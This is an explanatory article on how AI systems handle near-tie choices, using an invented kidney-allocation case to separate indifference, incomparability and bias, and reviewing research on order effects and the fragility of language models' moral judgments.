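# What an AI should do when a choice is close to a tie: choose, abstain, defer or disclose

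## What a close call is and what an AI can do about one

A near tie, or close call, is a choice in which no option is clearly better than another by the chooser's own standards. People face close calls daily and settle most of them without much thought. They are a harder problem for AI systems, which hospitals, employers and courts use to help make decisions about people. In a close call, a system may give a firm answer that a trivial change of wording would have reversed. Such a reversal can mean that the system is faulty, or only that it had no preference to begin with.

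In an invented case, a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who could use it, Alvarez and Brandt. The transplant coordinator pastes both records into an AI assistant, Alvarez's first, and asks it to name only the patient who should receive the kidney. The assistant answers "Alvarez". To check, a colleague asks the same question with the same records, changing only the order so that Brandt's comes first, and the assistant answers "Brandt".

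Under *Kidney Transplantation* (2024), the allocation policy of the United Kingdom's blood and transplant service (NHSBT), a computer algorithm ranks the eligible patients for nearly every kidney from a deceased donor. It uses points for factors such as waiting time, tissue match and the age gap between donor and recipient. Researchers have used the simpler question of which of two patients should get one kidney because it isolates the value judgment. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people this question in *Indecision Modeling*, and Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models in *Who Gets the Kidney?*.

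### Five ways the choice can look balanced

Suppose Alvarez and Brandt are both 45, have both waited four years, match the donor equally well and stand to gain the same number of years from a transplant. The two options are equal by every standard the hospital applies. A chooser who sees this is indifferent, so any small improvement to one option settles the choice. If Brandt had waited one month longer, the kidney would go to Brandt. Allocation bodies plan for exact ties. The US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, OPTN (2024), ranks otherwise similar kidney candidates by their total points and, if those are equal, puts the candidate who registered earlier first.

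Now suppose Alvarez has waited six years, while Brandt has waited two but would probably gain more years of life from the kidney. The coordinator may know all of this precisely, judge neither patient the better choice, and still not think their claims equal. Another month of waiting would slightly strengthen Alvarez's claim without settling the choice, so by the small-improvement test the claims are not equal. Two options are incomparable in this broad sense when neither is better and they are not equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls this broad relation incommensurability and reserves "incomparable" for options that stand in no positive relation of value at all. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that many pairs of the broader kind do stand in a positive relation, which she calls parity and adds to better, worse and equal as a fourth.

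Incomparability is a relation between options, not between objectives, as Wang (2025) says in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Two options can therefore be comparable even when the things at stake differ in kind. Waiting time and years of life differ in kind in every version of the case, yet if Brandt stood to gain only one extra day, hardly anyone would hesitate.

Wang also separates this kind of hardness from ignorance, using Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. The student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and exactly how his mother would fare, and the choice would remain hard. (A minority of philosophers disagree and hold that all such hardness comes down to something the chooser does not know.)

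The kidney case can also look balanced because information is missing. Suppose the laboratory has not yet returned Brandt's cross-match, the test of whether a patient's antibodies would attack the donor organ. If the result is bad, Brandt cannot take the kidney and there is no choice to make. If it is good, Brandt has the stronger claim. Averaged over both results, the two patients come out about even. But one of them is clearly the right recipient, and someone could find out which by phoning the laboratory, so a coin toss would be more obviously foolish here than in any other version of the case.

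In another version, every test result is in, and the doubt is about morality. On one moral view, a scarce organ should go to whoever has waited longest, so Alvarez gets it. On another, it should go to whoever would gain the most life from it, so Brandt does. A chooser who thinks one of these views is correct but does not know which is morally uncertain. This differs from incomparability, although both can involve the same two facts about the patients. A chooser who faces incomparable options may have no doubt about which moral view is correct. She accepts that waiting time and benefit both count, but finds that together they do not rank the patients.

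Lastly, a group may be evenly split even though nobody in it is in doubt. The surgeon is sure the kidney should go to Alvarez, the kidney specialist is sure it should go to Brandt, and the ethics committee splits down the middle with every member confident. An assistant that learned from the judgments of many such people could favor each patient in half of its answers, even though none of those people was undecided. Dickerson and colleagues therefore treat disagreement and indecision as separate things that a model should represent. In its January 2026 announcement of a new constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic also names both moral uncertainty and disagreement as conditions under which the model has to make real decisions.

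These sources can overlap, and a single pair of patients might involve three of them at once. They are still worth distinguishing because they call for very different remedies. A laboratory test can supply a missing cross-match, but a committee that disagrees about fairness needs another way to decide, such as a vote.

People also hesitate for reasons that have little to do with how close the options are. McElfresh and colleagues list several from psychology and economics: both options may be too poor to accept, both may be so attractive that giving one up hurts, or a person may not want to "play god" and would rather someone else took responsibility. A doctor who declines to choose between Alvarez and Brandt for that last reason may know which of them has the better claim.

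### When a changed answer is a defect

The assistant's switch from Alvarez to Brandt is an instance of frame-dependence, which means giving different answers to the same choice when only its wording, order or format changes. This violates a rule of the standard theory of rational choice. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), use the name invariance for the rule that different representations of one choice problem should yield the same preference. They count it among the theory's least disputed principles, so basic that most theorists assume it without stating it. In one of their examples, about treatments for lung cancer, "Of 100 people having surgery, 34 are alive after five years" and "of 100 people having surgery, 66 die within five years" report the same fact, so a patient who chooses surgery after reading one should choose it after reading the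 other.

Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, count two descriptions as the same problem if the chooser would recognise them as equivalent on seeing them together. The kidney question easily meets this criterion, because anyone who saw the two lists side by side would call them one question.

The usual argument that a violation is a defect starts from the premise that a variation gives no reason to choose differently if it doesn't affect the outcome. Alvarez's place at the top of a pasted list is not a fact about what Alvarez needs or deserves. If that place determines who gets the kidney, the person who typed the list has chosen the recipient, perhaps without knowing.

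Frame-dependence can also lead people to choose options that are worse by their own standards. Tversky and Kahneman show this with two decisions, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Someone who considers each decision alone may well take the sure gain and then gamble on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better at the same odds. Presenting the decisions separately hides a mistake that would be obvious if they were combined.

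On a rival view, not every reversal is a mistake. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, point out that invariance rests on two assumptions that usually go unstated. The first is that the descriptions carry the same information. Reordering a list sometimes changes the information it carries. Transplant services, for example, rank candidates from the top down, so an assistant could reasonably take first place as a hint about priority. The second assumption is completeness, which requires that for any two options the chooser either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal.

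Completeness is a demanding requirement. Sher and McKenzie give the example of a mug that is worth somewhere between $5 and $10 to its owner, with no exact price at which the owner would be indifferent. If a chooser has not ranked two options against each other, and no other available option beats either of them, then the choice can be frame-dependent, changing with how the options are described, without ever being suboptimal, because there is no preference for the wording to override.

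Something similar holds for a chooser who is exactly indifferent, since either answer is then as good as the other. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) presents a formal model of choice that includes this situation as a special case, in which all the options have the same underlying value and the frame alone makes one more likely than another. *Utility Engineering* (2025) applies the rival reading to language models. It interprets a model's habit of picking whichever option is labeled "A" as its way of expressing indifference when the question allows no other way.

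Sher and McKenzie say that the rival reading excuses a reversal only if the chooser never takes an option that another option clearly beats. If the record had shown that Brandt's body would reject the kidney, an assistant that named Brandt whenever Brandt was listed first would be defective by anyone's standard. The reading is also much harder to defend when the options are balanced because a test result is missing, since either answer is then premature, or because a committee is split, since the order of the list then decides which half gets its way. Even when either patient would be an acceptable choice, a coordinator who receives a single name will naturally assume there was a reason for choosing that patient.

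### What the assistant can do

The coordinator helped create that impression by demanding only one name. This made the question a forced choice, a format that requires picking one of the listed options and doesn't allow "neither" or "unsure". An assistant with no preference must still give a name, which looks just like a considered verdict. If the format is looser, or the assistant may depart from it, the assistant can respond in four ways.

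It can choose, which here means naming a patient.

The AI can abstain, which means it gives no verdict and does not make the choice. Computer scientists often use the word more widely. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, but places it on a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and answers that present several perspectives without preferring one. Under the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether language models hold back on unanswerable questions, "I am not sure" also counts as an abstention. The narrow sense is the useful one for the coordinator, because "I am not sure, but Alvarez" still gives a name to act on, while "I can't say" does not.

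It can defer, which means passing the choice to a person; engineers often call this "escalating". Unlike abstention, deferral needs a recipient, such as the surgeon on duty or the ethics committee. Asking a question counts as deferral only when it hands over part of the choice. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, calls for clarifying questions when an action depends on assumptions about what the user intends. An assistant that asks "Has the cross-match come back?" is requesting a fact and keeps the choice. If it asks "Does this hospital put waiting time or expected benefit first?", it hands over the part of the choice that matters most.

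People can defer to others on the choice of a rule as well as on a single case. Wang describes how researchers simulated hundreds of possible policies for sharing donated livers across the United States to show which were worse than another on every count. The researchers left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

The AI can also disclose, which means telling the person concerned that the choice was close and why. Much of the value of disclosure is in the reason. "These patients are equal on every criterion you gave me" and "one of these records lacks a cross-match" both report a close call, but the coordinator should respond to them quite differently.

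The assistant can combine disclosure with choosing, abstaining or deferring. It can choose and disclose: "Alvarez, because of the longer wait, but it is close, and a rule that put expected benefit first would favour Brandt." It can defer and explain to the surgeon why the choice is difficult. It can also mix choosing with deferring by recommending a patient and leaving the final decision to the surgeon. Choosing and abstaining can overlap too. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for cases where a model says it cannot answer but then gives a tentative answer anyway.

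Something happens by default when nobody chooses, so an assistant that abstains may still wrong someone, even though it names nobody. McElfresh and colleagues cite the extreme case of *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard orders a mother to pick which of her two children will die and will kill both if she refuses.

In the hospital case, what happens if the assistant doesn't choose depends on how long the kidney has been in storage. Under NHSBT's rules, a kidney from a donor declared dead by brain-stem criteria enters a fast-track scheme after six hours in cold storage if no centre has accepted it for transplant. The limit is three hours for a donor whose circulation had stopped. NHSBT then offers the kidney to the transplant centres that have signed up for such offers, and Alvarez and Brandt may both lose it. The same could happen if the assistant defers to the surgeon and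 the surgeon is slow to reply. If the hospital had its own ranked list, however, and the assistant said nothing, the kidney would go to whichever patient ranked higher.

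## Why answers change with the wording when options are nearly equal

The transplant assistant named whichever patient came first on the list. A simple statistical model of choice shows how this can happen and why it happens mostly when the two options are close.

The model belongs to a family called random utility models. The value a chooser gives each option varies from one occasion to the next, and the chooser takes whichever option has the higher value at the time. In the best-known version, Bradley–Terry, the chance of choosing an option is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1) of the difference between the two values. To allow for wording, statisticians add a bias term to this difference, a fixed amount that favours one option under a given wording. *DIAL* (2026) traces the term for order effects to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver, and *Accounting for Bias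 Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that anyone who ranks language models by pairwise comparison should include such a term.

For the kidney, the formula is

P(Alvarez) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap + bias) / noise))

Here the gap is the value the assistant puts on choosing Alvarez minus the value it puts on choosing Brandt. The bias is positive when Alvarez comes first in the list and negative when Brandt does. The noise is the size of the wobble. The table uses a noise of 1 and a bias of plus or minus 0.5.

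| Gap in Alvarez's favour | Chance of "Alvarez", Alvarez listed first | Chance of "Alvarez", Brandt listed first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% |
| 3 | 97% | 92% |

With a gap of 0.1, an assistant that answers the question many times will mostly say "Alvarez" when the options are in one order and mostly "Brandt" when they are in the other. With a gap of 3, it will mostly say "Alvarez" in either order, even though the bias is just as strong.

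In the formula, the chance of "Alvarez" exceeds 50% whenever the gap plus the bias is above zero. Swapping the order reverses the sign of the bias but leaves the gap unchanged, so the majority answer flips only when the gap is smaller than the bias. Noise changes only the size of the majority. With very little noise, the assistant will name the first patient almost every time. If the noise in the first row fell to 0.1, the chance of "Alvarez" would rise from 65% to 99.8% when Alvarez is listed first and fall from 40% to 2% when Alvarez is listed second.

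Noise does matter to someone who asks only once in each order, as the coordinator's colleague did. At a gap of 0.1, the formula gives a 53% chance that the two answers name different patients. Without bias, the chance would still be 50%, so one reversal is very weak evidence that the wording affected the answer. Even at a gap of 3, about one such check in ten will produce a reversal.

Under this rule, whether two options are "nearly equal" also depends on the model, because a gap is small only relative to the model's bias, and biases differ a great deal between models. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports a test of four "LLM judges", language models that compare other models' work. Each judge compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the steadiest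 judge and 53% for the least steady. Since the judges all did the same task, they probably differed in bias or in how well they could tell the summaries apart, rather than in how many ties they were given.

Some direct evidence suggests that reversals are more common when gaps are small. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) had a model compare scientific papers in both orders and found that its verdicts were more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart. The relationship was weak, perhaps because human reviewers' scores are only a rough guide to the gap in the model's own assessments.

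### Asking in both orders

Researchers who want to measure the gap rather than the bias usually ask the question in both orders and average the answers. In the first row of the table, averaging 65% and 40% gives 52%, almost exactly the formula's result with no bias.

Averaging over both orders works less well when the judge strongly favors one position. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that averaging correctly gives 50% for a true tie but makes real differences look smaller. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, and then compares two answers whose quality differs by 1 in log-odds. An unbiased judge would choose the better answer 73% of the time. The biased judge chooses it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, for an average of 60%. Close to a tie, averaging multiplies the apparent strength of preference by about 1 −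 D², where D is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equal answers minus the rate at which it picks the second. Here D is 0.8, so only 36% of the strength remains. Among the 15 real judges that Liu and colleagues could compare, the median kept 93%, though Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%.

If the probabilities are known, the bias can be corrected exactly. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) proved in *BayesJudge* that the two orders together separate the gap from the bias on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the other. The log-odds of the first row's 65% and 40% are 0.6 and −0.4. Half their sum, 0.1, is the gap, and half their difference, 0.5, is the bias. Systems often return an answer without a probability, so researchers have to estimate the bias from many swapped pairs.

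Neither method helps much with an extreme case in Liu and colleagues' data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. Averaging would make it look indifferent between almost any two answers. An average of 50% can come from a real tie or from a bias so strong that it hides every difference.

### Is "always A" a way of saying "I don't mind"?

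This matters for the claim in *Utility Engineering* that a model can express indifference by always picking the same letter. The study asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowed only "A" or "B" as answers, and averaged the results over both orders. It defends the averaging in an appendix.

Its main example is a choice between money and a car. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option carried that label. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. So GPT-4o did have preferences about money and cars, and the order changed its choice only at $3,000. The researchers also found, across a wide range of models, that averaging answers over both orders made the fitted values noticeably better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. They concluded that order effects don't negate a model's preferences, and that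 "always pick A" is a learned strategy for conveying indifference.

The first half of this seems right, since an order effect on one pair doesn't show that a model lacks preferences on other pairs. The second half goes beyond the evidence, because a simple position bias acting on a small gap would produce the same data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap between the money and the car is −6 at $1,000, zero at $3,000 and 6 at $10,000, and that the label "A" adds 3 in favor of whichever option has it. With noise of 1, the formula makes each of GPT-4o's six answers at least 95% likely, without any term for an intention to convey something.

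The improved prediction doesn't separate the two accounts either. Averaging largely cancels a constant push whatever its origin, so the fit should improve in both cases. The direction of the effect doesn't separate them. In a handful of low-confidence pairs sampled from each model, GPT-4o tended towards "A" while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Both a constant bias and a strategy in which each model had settled on its own letter would produce this pattern.

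The two accounts predict different results when the model has a modest preference. If the model picks by letter to express indifference, the letter should stop mattering as soon as it has such a preference. A bias would override modest preferences too, and would still shift the odds a little on lopsided choices, as in the last row of the table. The car example doesn't test modest preferences, because it jumps from a near tie to sums roughly three times larger or smaller. None of this evidence concerns training, so it can't establish that the model learned the habit as a way to express indifference. I think the strategy reading is possible but unproven, and plain bias is the simpler explanation.

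The difference hardly matters to a coordinator who asks only once, because even if the letter is a signal, one answer isn't enough to interpret it.

### Stable rankings alongside unstable answers

Under the model of choice, an AI can reverse itself when someone swaps two lines of text and still have a coherent set of preferences, provided that most gaps between options are large. A recent replication of the utility-fitting method supports this. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They asked for choices within four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals of different species, and enacting different policies. They presented each pair in both orders, held back 5% of the pairs, and fitted a separate ranking for each model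 in each domain. The 28 rankings predicted the held-back choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, ranging from 0.889 to 1.000.

Some of those choices were easy because the options in three of the domains also varied in how many lives were saved, and nearly any sensible ranking puts saving 1,000 people above saving one. The policy domain had no such numbers and gave the lowest average accuracy, 0.921, which is still high. The accuracy doesn't measure how often a single answer in a single order would have flipped, because the fitting was designed to cancel that out.

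Zhou and Ackerman's main result is that the fitted "value" in the formula summarises choices between options and need not be anything the model will work for. When they told models that good work would bring about an outcome the model had ranked highly, blind judges preferred the resulting work over work done for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to make an effort raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%. A single noisy ranking also doesn't capture all the choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found cycles of preference that near ties don't explain.

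### Everyday dilemmas

Pairs of one-line outcomes are very different from the choices people bring to an assistant. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses more similar cases. It draws on 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each post: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

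A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote every post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as removing an inessential sentence or changing the weather. Two changed the viewpoint, retelling the story in the third person or in the first person without Reddit language. The other six added a persuasive line, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's usual verdict on the original post.

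Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, persuasive lines flipped 10.8%, and changes of viewpoint flipped 24.3%. Of these flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, which matters to the person asking.

In a separate test, the researchers kept the story the same and changed the protocol, or how they asked for the verdict. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). The table shows each model's flip rates and how often three runs on the same unedited post did not all give the same verdict.

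| Model | Three identical runs disagree | Surface edit | Change of viewpoint | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the first column as a noise floor and conclude that surface edits add little to it. This comparison understates the effect of the edits a little, because three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than one new run has to depart from the usual verdict. The true noise floor for a single flip should therefore be lower, and surface edits probably do have a small effect of their own, most clearly in GPT-4.1.

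Most of the viewpoint effect can't come from the change of narrator, because the original posts were already in the first person and the first-person rewrite still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrite. Both rewrites also removed the forum's language, and the researchers changed the instructions and answer labels to match. Instead of choosing between labels like "You're the Asshole" and "Not the Asshole", a model now chose between labels like "At fault" and "Not at fault". Those are arguably different questions, since someone can be slightly at fault without deserving to be called an asshole.

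The protocol figures come from a smaller sample, in which the researchers gave each of the four blame verdicts an equal share. That over-represents the verdicts most likely to flip, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the 7.5% and 24.3%, and it weakens the paper's conclusion that protocol matters more than any other factor. The most striking figure, 55%, is also the least reliable. It is the share of judgments that differed from the original ones when the models received only the story, with no request for a verdict. Another model had to sort these free-form replies into categories, and even two human raters agreed on only about two-thirds of them.

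### How much of this near ties explain

Several findings fit the near-tie account well. The researchers asked each model about 200 unedited posts fifteen times and measured how widely its verdicts spread. The posts on which a model wavered were also the ones on which rewriting tended to flip it, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. (The paper's abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures come from an analysis that kept the answers used to measure wavering separate from the one used to count flips.)

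The flip rate also varied with the original verdict. "No one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time and "all at fault" 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for verdicts that blamed the narrator and 8.9% for those that blamed the other party. The order of these rates is more trustworthy than their levels, because they are too high to average 12.4%, the rate the paper reports for all rewrites, and another passage gives 30.2% for "no one at fault".

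In one fragile case, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, given that caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. The original verdict was plausibly a close call, but a model can also be confident that no one is to blame, so the clustering is only indirect evidence of near ties.

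Longer reasoning made little difference to consistency, as one might expect if the difficulty lies in the dilemmas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols 69.2% of the time with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so 61.3% of the time and its standard model 58.6%. The reasoning models usually double-checked themselves on the same dilemmas, and verdicts were least stable on those.

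But wavering accounts for only between 5% and 24% of the variation in flips, based on correlations of 0.23 to 0.49. Even posts where a model almost always gave the same verdict had a predicted flip rate of 15% to 25%. GPT-4.1 was the most self-consistent of the four models, yet moving the same instructions to a different place flipped 39% of its verdicts, against 11% for Claude on the same sample. The near-tie account probably can't explain all of this, but it can explain some, because a model with very little noise will repeat itself even on a near tie, which makes wavering a poor measure of how close the options are.

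The account also risks explaining too much, because any flip counts as a "near tie" in the formula if the bias is large enough. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the answer stayed the same through every surface edit but flipped when the viewpoint changed. Their gaps may have been larger than the small bias and smaller than the big one, or the rewrite may have changed what the story implied and so changed the gap itself. A flip after a trivial edit is decent evidence that the options were close, provided it is repeated often enough to rule out noise. The evidence is much weaker after a heavy rewrite, because the flip may be due more to the rewrite than to how close the options were.

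## How to tell indifference from bias and from incomparability

An assistant that picks whichever of two patients is listed first, even when the order is swapped, may be indifferent between them, may find them incomparable, or may slightly prefer one but have a stronger bias towards the first option. Telling these explanations apart takes several tests, because each test separates only some of them.

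### Repeating the question

The simplest test is to ask the AI the same question, word for word, many times. If the answers split, the choice is close relative to the random variation in the AI's answers. Unanimous answers are less informative, because a clear preference and a strong bias both produce them. Repetition can't separate indifference from incomparability, because in both cases nothing about the options settles the answer.

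People also answer hard cases inconsistently. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies covers 52 people. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. An AI whose answers vary this much on a hard kidney case is about as consistent as a person.

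Complexity alone doesn't explain why people wavered on the controversial pairs, because one of the easy pairs also differed in all five features and people still gave their usual answer 99% of the time. Closeness mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature and scored the patients accordingly. On the controversial pairs, people wavered more when their two scores were closer (the rank correlation between stability and the difference in scores was 0.54). This link is partly circular, because the answers to the repeated pairs also went into the estimates. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 404 people, avoided this problem by estimating the weights from the other pairs only. Answers changed 6% to 20% of the time on average, and again more often when the scores were close.

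Keswani and colleagues also found that some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Someone like that has changed how she decides, so her split answers don't show a tie. Ten answers that alternate between the patients and ten that switch from one patient to the other halfway through both give each patient a 50% share, so a tester should look at the order of the answers as well as the total.

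### Swapping the order and the labels

Order averaging can't distinguish indifference from incomparability either, because both give about 50%. A strong bias that hides a mild preference also gives about 50%, but the log-odds method can reveal that preference if the system reports probabilities.

A proper swap should change the labels as well as the order. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". If "A" always labels the patient at the top, a bias towards the letter can't be distinguished from a bias towards the position.

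### Improving one option

The small-improvement test can distinguish indifference from incomparability. Adding a month to Alvarez's waiting time should settle the choice if the patients are exactly equal, but not if they are incomparable.

The test needs a control, because an assistant that ignores a month of waiting would also fail to react. The tester should ask the assistant to choose between Alvarez with the extra month and an otherwise identical patient without it. Failure to react in the original test can be evidence of incomparability only if the assistant chooses Alvarez here.

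The table applies the logistic formula to three invented choosers, with noise of 0.1. The extra month is worth 0.3 and five extra years are worth 2. The indifferent chooser has no bias, nor does the chooser who finds the patients incomparable, who tosses a coin when neither is better. The biased chooser values Alvarez 0.3 above Brandt but adds 1 to whoever comes first. Each cell gives the chance of naming Alvarez (in the control, the improved Alvarez) when Alvarez comes first and when Alvarez comes second.

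| Question | Indifferent | Incomparable | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez or Brandt | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% |
| Alvarez with an extra month, or Brandt | 95%, 95% | 50%, 50% | 100%, 2% |
| Control: Alvarez with or without the month | 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% | 100%, 0% |
| Alvarez with five extra years, or Brandt | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The extra month settles the choice only for the indifferent chooser. The control separates the other two choosers. The one who finds the patients incomparable recognises the month as an improvement, but doesn't prefer Alvarez to Brandt because of it. The biased chooser follows the list even in the control.

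The large improvement in the last row settles the choice for every chooser. An assistant that still followed the list order at that point would be passing over a clearly better option, which is a defect on any view. A tester can also measure the bias by adding to Alvarez's waiting time until the answer stops depending on the order. For the biased chooser, that happens once the added time is worth more than 0.7.

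Real choosers are noisier than these. With noise of 1, the indifferent chooser would name the improved Alvarez only 57% of the time, and reliably distinguishing that from 50% would take hundreds of answers. The control can also mislead, because two records that differ in a single line are easy to compare. A chooser might always notice the extra month in the control but overlook it among the many differences between Alvarez and Brandt, which would make a noisy tie look like incomparability.

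### Comparing three options

Exact ties carry over from pair to pair. If Alvarez ties with Brandt and Brandt ties with a third patient, Carter, then Alvarez ties with Carter. Incomparability does not always carry over, because the improved Alvarez beats the original while neither beats Brandt. The table lists what each explanation predicts when noise is low.

| Test | Indifference | Incomparability | Bias hiding a mild preference |
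|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Answers split, or follow a habit | Answers split, or follow a habit | Same position nearly every time |
| Swap the order | Average near 50%, no gap in the log-odds | Average near 50%, no gap in the log-odds | Average near 50%, but a gap in the log-odds |
| Small improvement | Improved option wins in both orders | No change, though the improved option beats its original | Position still decides, even in the control |
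| Large improvement | Improved option wins | Improved option wins | Improved option wins once the gap exceeds the bias |
| Three options | Ties carry over | Ties do not carry over | One consistent ranking, after correcting for order |

Bias can also accompany indifference or incomparability, so an assistant may match two columns at once.

Some choosers match none of these patterns because their choices run in a circle: Alvarez over Brandt, Brandt over Carter, and Carter over Alvarez. Position bias alone can create a false circle. An assistant that always names the first patient will produce one if the tester lists Alvarez before Brandt, Brandt before Carter, and Carter before Alvarez. Noise can also produce one when all three patients are close to tied. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, note that people's circular choices are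 concentrated among items of nearly equal value.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise alone explains language models' circular choices. They gave seven open-weight models every pairing of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which US city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. If a model has one ranking plus independent noise, and picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60%, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than one noisy ranking allows, even when the researchers analysed each prompt wording and order separately. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

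Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several internally consistent rankings. This often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of rankings varied widely. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers required the equivalent of about five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's required only one. Gemma's ranking resembled the most common one in human data, which favors protecting children and pregnant women.

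When several rankings fit one model's choices, they don't necessarily represent several moral outlooks, because the same pattern appeared in questions of fact. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices put Denver third by population, while its main ranking put Denver forty-first. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. No evidence outside the choice data yet confirms that the fitted rankings correspond to anything inside the models.

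### Reversals that closeness does not explain

Training can create reversals that have little to do with how close the options are. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared four models with 285 people in the United States. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. They also leaned towards answering "no", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" recommended.

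Of these two biases, only the preference for inaction can be a moral view. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it, and a model that held this view would keep it when the question was reworded. The word "no" stands for different actions in different versions of the question, so a pull towards it can't be a view about the dilemma.

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had both biases, but the untuned version and one tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. So the difficulty of the dilemmas can't be the whole explanation.

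A model may answer "no" because it is biased towards the word itself, towards the position where the word appears, or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied these three factors separately in ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million answers. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no", 0.21 towards the option printed last, and almost none towards accepting or rejecting the proposal.

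Conversely, GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning turned off looked nearly unbiased when Huang compared "do you approve?" with "do you oppose?", but neutral labels revealed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Passing a simple reversal test therefore doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, since different biases can cancel out. The models weren't simply indifferent either, because their ratings of the same actions on numerical scales were fairly stable across wordings and agreed well with their free-text decisions (a median correlation of 0.87).

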